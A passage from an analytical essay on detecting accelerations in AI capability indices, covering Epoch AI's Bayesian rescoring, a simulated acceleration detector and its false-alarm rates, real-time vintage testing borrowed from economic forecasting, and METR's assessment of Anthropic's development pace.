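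The headline also depends on how Epoch AI classifies models. For simplicity, it counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, was not a reasoning model, and it scored 140.6, three points above GPT-4.5. Including it in the non-reasoning series would extend that series' trend line and change its slope, but would not affect the overall frontier.

### Whether one company caused the break

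The frontier series does not show whether the whole industry sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts still active in November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the 2024 break was an acceleration by OpenAI. OpenAI then led the frontier for a while, so its trend and the industry's became almost the same. On this account, Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration only in late 2025.

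The September scores broadly support this. OpenAI's best score rose by about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then by 17 points a year until GPT-5. Anthropic's rose by about 11 points a year between Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13 points a year from then until September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. These rates are rough because they use only the first and last models in each period, but the difference in timing between the two companies is large.

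If nostalgebraist is right, the frontier trend is poor evidence of what caused an acceleration. A company's progress can speed up for months while it is still catching up, but the frontier will not reflect this until the company takes the lead. The estimated date of the acceleration then depends partly on how far behind the company started.

### The change to a Bayesian model

In early November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates every score in the index. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change was meant to provide better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between AI models. A Bayesian model produces a probability distribution for the scores, which users can use to calculate how likely one AI model is to be better than another.

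In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, report that under the new method Astra has a 72 per cent probability of being more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

Past scores also changed, by an average of about one point for models stronger than GPT-4, according to Bogaart and colleagues. They do not give a new break date, and changes of this average size could affect the trend in many different ways. If the changes go in random directions, they will mostly cancel out.

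A shift in one direction would matter more, but the refits suggest that the effect would still be limited. With the September scores up to December 2025, raising all four frontier scores from GPT-4 to GPT-4o by one point moves the best break from 2 May to 13 May 2024, and lowering them by one point moves it to 9 April. In both cases, the later slope is between 1.8 and 2.0 times the earlier one. Larger changes to the scores of models from 2021 and 2022 could matter more, and the reported average does not cover those models.

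Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the new index is affected by how perfect scores are handled. In the index's formula, a model can score exactly 100 per cent only if its capability is infinite. A calculation that converts scores back into capabilities therefore has to clip perfect scores, which means replacing them with slightly lower ones. With a slope of 1, a score of 99 per cent puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9 per cent puts it 6.9 units above. The strongest models are the most likely to get perfect scores, so the choice of replacement could affect the newest part of the trend most.

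That part of the trend may already include a new acceleration. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174, five points above Astra. The trend that Epoch AI fitted in September predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90 per cent interval reaching almost 174. Fable 5.2 is above that interval by less than the new method changed scores on average. Bogaart and colleagues call it only one data point. Refitting the September trend to the Bayesian scores would put the old and new models on the same scale and show how much of the gap between Fable 5.2 and the trend remains.

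## Testing an acceleration detector on the data available at each date

Epoch AI's analysis of the April 2024 break appeared 20 months later. A group that wants to notice the next acceleration sooner needs a detector, a fixed rule for checking new data as they arrive and raising an alarm when the pace seems to have changed. Ho and colleagues built one on the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and tested it on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had sped up.

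### What the simulation found

The detector estimates every model's capability from its benchmark scores, keeps the frontier models and fits a two-segment trend with a free break date. It signals an acceleration if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeds a threshold.

In the paper's example settings, 600 models come out at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Capability rises by 0.35 units a year until the start of 2027, when the pace doubles. Individual models scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 0.05. There are 30 benchmarks, whose difficulty keeps rising at the old pace, and each model is tested on a random quarter of them.

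With moderate noise, the detector identified a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 per cent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration had little effect on detection time.

Ho and colleagues also ran the detector on simulated data with no acceleration. It gave a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 14 to 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

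Sensitivity to small rises probably explains both the speed and the false alarms. After three months at the doubled pace, a typical model is less than 0.09 units above the old trend, which is under twice the standard deviation of the scatter. A rule sensitive enough to detect such a small rise will often give a false alarm when a few models are above the trend by chance.

An alarm from this detector is therefore weak evidence. If a real doubling happens in one period out of ten and the detector never misses it, only 23 per cent of alarms are correct at a false-alarm rate of 38 per cent. The share of correct alarms rises to 44 per cent if the false-alarm rate is 14 per cent, and falls to 17 per cent if it is 54 per cent.

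### What the simulation left out

Ho and colleagues simulated missing scores when they generated their data, as Appendix D of the paper describes. Each simulated model takes only some of the benchmarks, and they dropped any score below 5 or above 95 per cent. Scores in the simulation are missing at random and stay missing, whereas in a real database many are missing because nobody has run the test yet, and the newest models have the most gaps.

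The appendix describes no late entries, corrected scores or changed release dates. It adds random variation to the capabilities and difficulties but describes no error in the scores. The printed formula leaves out the variation in capability after the acceleration, which would make detection easier, though this may just be a mistake in the paper. A footnote says the appendix contains a detailed analysis of false alarms, but it doesn't. The appendix also lists different accelerations from those in the main text. The code is public, so others can check which settings produced the published rates.

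The estimated delay of two to three months is optimistic because it doesn't account for late entries. If the scores of new models take a month to reach the database, the detector can't respond to them until a month after release. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, which set a record, was missing from Epoch AI's table in the month of its release.

The effect on false alarms is harder to guess. A score that is too high when first published can set off an alarm that a later correction removes, while one that is too low can hide a real acceleration. The 38 per cent rate applies to a database that nobody revises, so the rate for a real one could be higher or lower.

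The paper's test on historical data used a single vintage from late 2025, so it doesn't show whether the detector would have raised an alarm in, say, January 2025. On that vintage, the acceleration was just under the twofold threshold. When Ho and colleagues included the sparser data from before 2023, the ratio of the slopes fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024. In January 2025, with only a few months of data after the break, the estimated ratio would have been very unstable, so it could have risen above 2 and later fallen back.

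### How to run a real-time test

Finding out requires running the detector again at each past date, in five steps:

1. Recover a dated vintage for each run, including the benchmark scores, release dates and categories that went into the index.
2. Run the whole pipeline on each vintage, from the fit of the capability scores to the choice of frontier models and the trend.
3. Record every alarm with its date, the estimated break date and the ratio of the slopes, including alarms that later disappear.
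4. Decide before the first run which later vintage will define the true break.
5. Score the delay, the false alarms and the withdrawn alarms.

The test has to recompute the whole index from the data available at each date, not just rerun the detector on the finished index, because a new benchmark result can shift the scores of models that nobody has retested. The detector's threshold also has to come from data before the test period. Otherwise the threshold may be chosen to fit the same data used to test it, as happened with recession rules that economists selected for their perfect record on past recessions.

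An alarm is false if the chosen later vintage shows no acceleration, and withdrawn if it disappears when the detector runs on a newer vintage. A withdrawn alarm can still turn out to be right, so the log should record false and withdrawn alarms separately.

The invented index introduced at the start shows how the scoring works. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when the later slope is at least 1.5 times the earlier one, and picks the earliest break date if several fit equally well. The table compares a real-time test with a pseudo-real-time test on the November 2025 vintage.

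| Date of run | Vintage of the time | November 2025 vintage, cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Alarm, break in Jan 2024, ratio 2 | No alarm |
| Feb 2025 | Alarm, break in Jan 2024, ratio 2 | Alarm, break in Jul 2024, ratio 3 |
| Aug 2025 | Alarm, break in Jan 2024, ratio 2 | Alarm, break in Jun 2024, ratio 2.5 |
| Nov 2025 | Alarm, break in Jun 2024, ratio 2.5 | Alarm, break in Jun 2024, ratio 2.5 |

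The detector raised its alarm in August 2024 when run on the data available at each date. The pseudo-real-time test, which uses revised data, puts the alarm in February 2025 and so makes the detector look six months slower than it was. The measured delay also depends on which vintage dates the acceleration. The August 2025 vintage puts the acceleration in January 2024, seven months before the alarm, while the November 2025 vintage puts it in June 2024, two months before. An analyst who chose the vintage after seeing the results could report whichever delay looked better.

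If the maintainers had corrected the July 2024 reading in October 2024 instead of a year later, the detector's alarm would have cleared that month, and the next reading would have triggered it again.

With real data, the true date of a break is uncertain. The interval for the 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index spans 17 months, so an alarm at the start of December 2024 could have come anywhere from three to 20 months after the break. In the simulation, Ho and colleagues could measure delays to within a few weeks because they had set the break date themselves.

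### What archives can recover

The best source for the data available at each date is a series of dated copies of the data file. Web archives hold copies of many public pages, but they save them at irregular intervals and often miss downloadable files. If a model is absent from a copy made in March and present in one made in June, it was added between those dates. The cautious choice is to leave the model out of every run that simulates a date before June, then repeat the test with March as the date it was added to see whether the result changes.

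A public code repository normally keeps earlier versions of each file with the date of each change, so an analyst can find the formula that was in use at a given time. If the database's maintainers also stored their data there, the repository contains old data vintages too. Running the old code on the old data should reproduce the figures published at the time. If it doesn't, the reconstruction is missing something.

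A last-modified date gives little information about an entry's earlier state. Suppose a database's staff add a model in July 2024, correct its score in January 2025 and fix a broken link in its entry in October 2026. From the last-modified date of October 2026, a reader cannot tell when the model was added, what its first score was or whether the latest edit changed any number. In a test on the data available in December 2024, leaving out every entry modified after 2024 would remove the model, although it was already in the database. Keeping the entry would mean using a score that was not corrected until January 2025.

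Even a proper archive may not contain first releases. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, points out that a series can enter an archive after many rounds of revision. Requesting the earliest possible date would then return an already revised value, so someone has to check when coverage begins for each series.

### How revisions change an alarm limit

Many monitoring systems use a simpler rule than a two-segment trend, raising an alarm when a reading differs from its expected value by more than a set limit. Analysts often choose that limit using revised data, because those are the data they have, and then apply it to first releases.

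Suppose revised readings are normally distributed around the trend with a standard deviation of σ, and the alarm goes off when a reading is more than 2σ above or below the trend. Then 4.6 per cent of readings will set off a false alarm.

The standard deviation of first releases can be above or below σ, depending on whether revisions are noise or news. If first releases contain measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.75σ, their own standard deviation is σ√(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25σ. The 2σ limit is then 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, and the false-alarm rate rises to 11 per cent. If revisions are news with a standard deviation of 0.6σ, the standard deviation of first releases is σ√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8σ. The limit is then 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the false-alarm rate falls to 1.2 per cent.

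When revisions are news, false alarms are rare, but real changes are also harder to detect. Suppose the statisticians start with the same noisy measurement but publish their best estimate of the final value, which is the measured deviation from the trend multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.75²), or 0.64. If readings then rise permanently by 2σ and the statisticians do not yet know it, first releases rise by only 1.28σ. The next table shows the effect on detection, assuming that the readings are independent.

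| | Revised readings | First releases, noise | First releases, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | σ | 1.25σ | 0.8σ |
| False alarms per reading | 4.6% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Chance of a false alarm in 12 readings | 43% | 75% | 14% |
| Chance of an alarm per reading after a rise of 2σ | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| Average wait for that alarm, in readings | 2 | 2 | 5.4 |

With monthly readings, an analyst who tested the limit on revised data would expect this alarm after two months, but with news revisions the average wait would be more than five. The table also shows how quickly false alarms build up when someone checks every month, even with perfect data.

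The percentages here assume, for convenience, that readings are normally distributed, which may not be true of AI scores. Ho and colleagues tested whether models' capabilities are normally distributed around the trend. One standard test found no conflict with a normal distribution, but three others rejected it. Readings in a frontier series are even less likely to be normally distributed, because the series keeps only the highest scores. If the readings aren't normal, the exact percentages would change, but a limit set from revised data would still be wrong for first releases.

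### Training on first releases

The obvious remedy is to set the detector's limit using the kind of data it will receive. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger made this argument for forecasting equations in *The Use and Abuse of "Real-Time" Data in Economic Forecasting* (2000; journal version 2003). Forecasters usually estimate an equation on the latest vintage available at the time of the forecast. This avoids hindsight, but it fits the equation mostly to heavily revised figures and then applies it to newly released ones.

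Koenig and colleagues instead estimate the equation on early releases, so that the data used to fit it have been revised about as much as the data used to make the forecast. They tried this on an equation that predicts US output growth from monthly figures for industrial production, employment and retail sales. They report that the resulting forecasts were clearly better than those from the usual method and compared favourably with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of professional forecasts.

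In the alarm example, training on first releases would give a limit of 2.5σ if revisions are noise and 1.6σ if they are news. In both cases, the false-alarm rate returns to 4.6 per cent, and each reading after the 2σ rise has a 34 per cent chance of triggering an alarm, so the average wait is about three readings. The results are identical because the news release is the noisy measurement multiplied by 0.64. An analyst who trains on first releases therefore doesn't need to know which kind of revision the database has.

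This approach needs saved first releases that were all produced by the same method. Epoch AI calculated the scores it published before November 2026 differently from its current ones, so the older scores are a poor guide to how much new first releases will vary.

### Modelling the revisions

Another remedy is to predict how the newest readings will be revised. Petropoulos and colleagues cite as an example a 2012 paper by Kishor and Koenig that models the revisions together with the fully revised values. The model uses past revisions of first releases to estimate the final values of the latest readings.

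In the noise example, if a first release is 2.5σ above the trend, the best estimate of its revised value is 0.64 × 2.5σ = 1.6σ, with a remaining standard deviation of 0.6σ. The probability that the revised reading will be above 2σ is therefore only 25 per cent. An organisation deciding whether to act can use that probability directly, whereas a limit shows only whether the reading was unusual.

The extra information depends on revisions continuing to behave as they did before. A model fitted to small corrections of individual scores could not have predicted METR's change of tasks or Epoch AI's change to a Bayesian method. As with output growth, it helps to compare two models' scores on an AI index only when both scores come from the same vintage. This removes a shift that affects every score equally, but not a change that stretches one part of the scale.

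*Should forecasters use real-time data to evaluate leading indicator models*, a study of German output, found that switching between real-time and final data had little effect on which indicator models forecast best. Revised data may therefore be good enough for choosing between two detectors. They are less suitable for estimating how often the chosen detector will be wrong, because errors can look deceptively small on the latest data. *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001) found this problem.

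### Data rules for a fair replay

Ahmed's September 2026 paper turns these ideas into precise rules. It proposes VINTAGE-TS, a version of the forecasting model Chronos-2 that also takes the revision history as an input. Some of the paper's citations are irrelevant, including one to a paper on map labels, but the data rules do not depend on them.

Each archived value was current for a known interval of dates. A forecast made on a given day can use only the values that were current that day and the history of revisions up to then. The date on which a value was later replaced is never an input, because it would reveal that a revision was coming. Older training examples keep their inputs as they stood at the time, even if those values have since been revised.

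The rules also set two targets for the model to predict, the first published value and the value in force 180 days later. Ahmed treats neither as the final truth. The later value can be used for training only after the 180 days have passed. If the archive ends before then, the target counts as missing and may not be filled in from the latest download. The same rule would suit an acceleration detector. An alarm from October 2026 with a 180-day target could not be scored until spring 2027.

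Ahmed's software includes a test that would be easy to copy. It changes every revision made after the forecast date, reruns the forecasts and checks that they stay the same. If changing only later corrections moves a detector's past alarms, the replay is using data that was not yet available. The paper also recommends keeping the raw files, the date of each download and a checksum, a short code that shows whether a file has changed.

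The evidence so far is against VINTAGE-TS as a forecasting method. Ahmed has tested only a simpler version on simulated series, and has not run the method on real economic data or with Chronos-2. In the first run, adding the revision history reduced the average error for the 180-day values from 0.748 to 0.717, a difference well within chance. Across five runs with different random numbers, it raised the error from 1.01 to 1.23. A model built on the assumption that errors shrink with age did best, at 0.92, but the simulated data had that property.

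To test the effect of hindsight, Ahmed replaced the past inputs with their later, revised values and changed nothing else. The error fell from 0.748 to 0.671 for the 180-day values, which could be chance, but rose from 0.98 to 1.17 for the first releases. Hindsight can therefore make a method look worse as well as better, so a poor result in a pseudo-real-time test does not prove that the method was poor at the time.

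### Whether there are enough vintages

A critic could object that a real-time test on AI databases would prove very little because the databases are young. There has been one widely accepted acceleration since 2023 and perhaps another in late 2025. A set of 24 monthly vintages would contain mostly the same models, so it would provide far fewer than 24 independent tests.

The objection holds for certifying a detector, because four quiet periods are too few. A detector with a 38 per cent chance of a false alarm in each period would still have a 15 per cent chance of getting through all four without one. Economists have a similar problem. Chauvet and Piger, for example, had only four recessions to test on.

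But a few vintages can be enough to show that a detector is fragile, such as when an alarm disappears after one routine correction or the break date jumps by a year between two monthly copies. A few vintages also give a rough idea of how large revisions are, which can make simulations more realistic. For example, 37 of the 98 notable models of 2024 in Stanford's AI Index were missing from the first published count. A simulation could withhold the same share of new models and add them over the following year. It should make late entries less common among frontier models, because Epoch AI adds prominent models sooner.

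Simulated corrections to scores could be drawn from the differences between saved vintages. Because a refit moves many scores at once, it would be better to copy all the changes between two vintages together than to sample them individually. Running the detector on thousands of these simulated histories would give false-alarm rates that include the effect of revisions. The results would still depend on future revisions resembling past ones, so a group that starts saving a copy of the database every month will be able to run a better test in two years than is possible now.

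### An acceleration that outsiders cannot replay

Some of the most important data never become public. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

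The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. One of METR's possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is that earlier Anthropic scores were too low. Saved vintages of the data could help find errors of this kind.

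The estimate also depends on whether it includes models that were not public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz says that one could argue from public models alone that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted quite well.

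The internal models appeared in November with earlier dates attached, so a real-time test of what the public could have detected in August must leave them out. A test of what Anthropic could have detected should include them, but only Anthropic has the records needed to run it. The difference between these tests matters for judging whether a warning came in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on non-public data, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

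Outsiders can still check part of the finding. nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's change of pace in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary Epoch index, without AECI or any internal model. Anyone with saved copies of that index could run a detector on Anthropic's models month by month and find when it would first have flagged the change. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, while nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got a boost from training reasoning models, as OpenAI had a year earlier. A detector run on the scores would flag an acceleration in either case, so it could not show which explanation is right.
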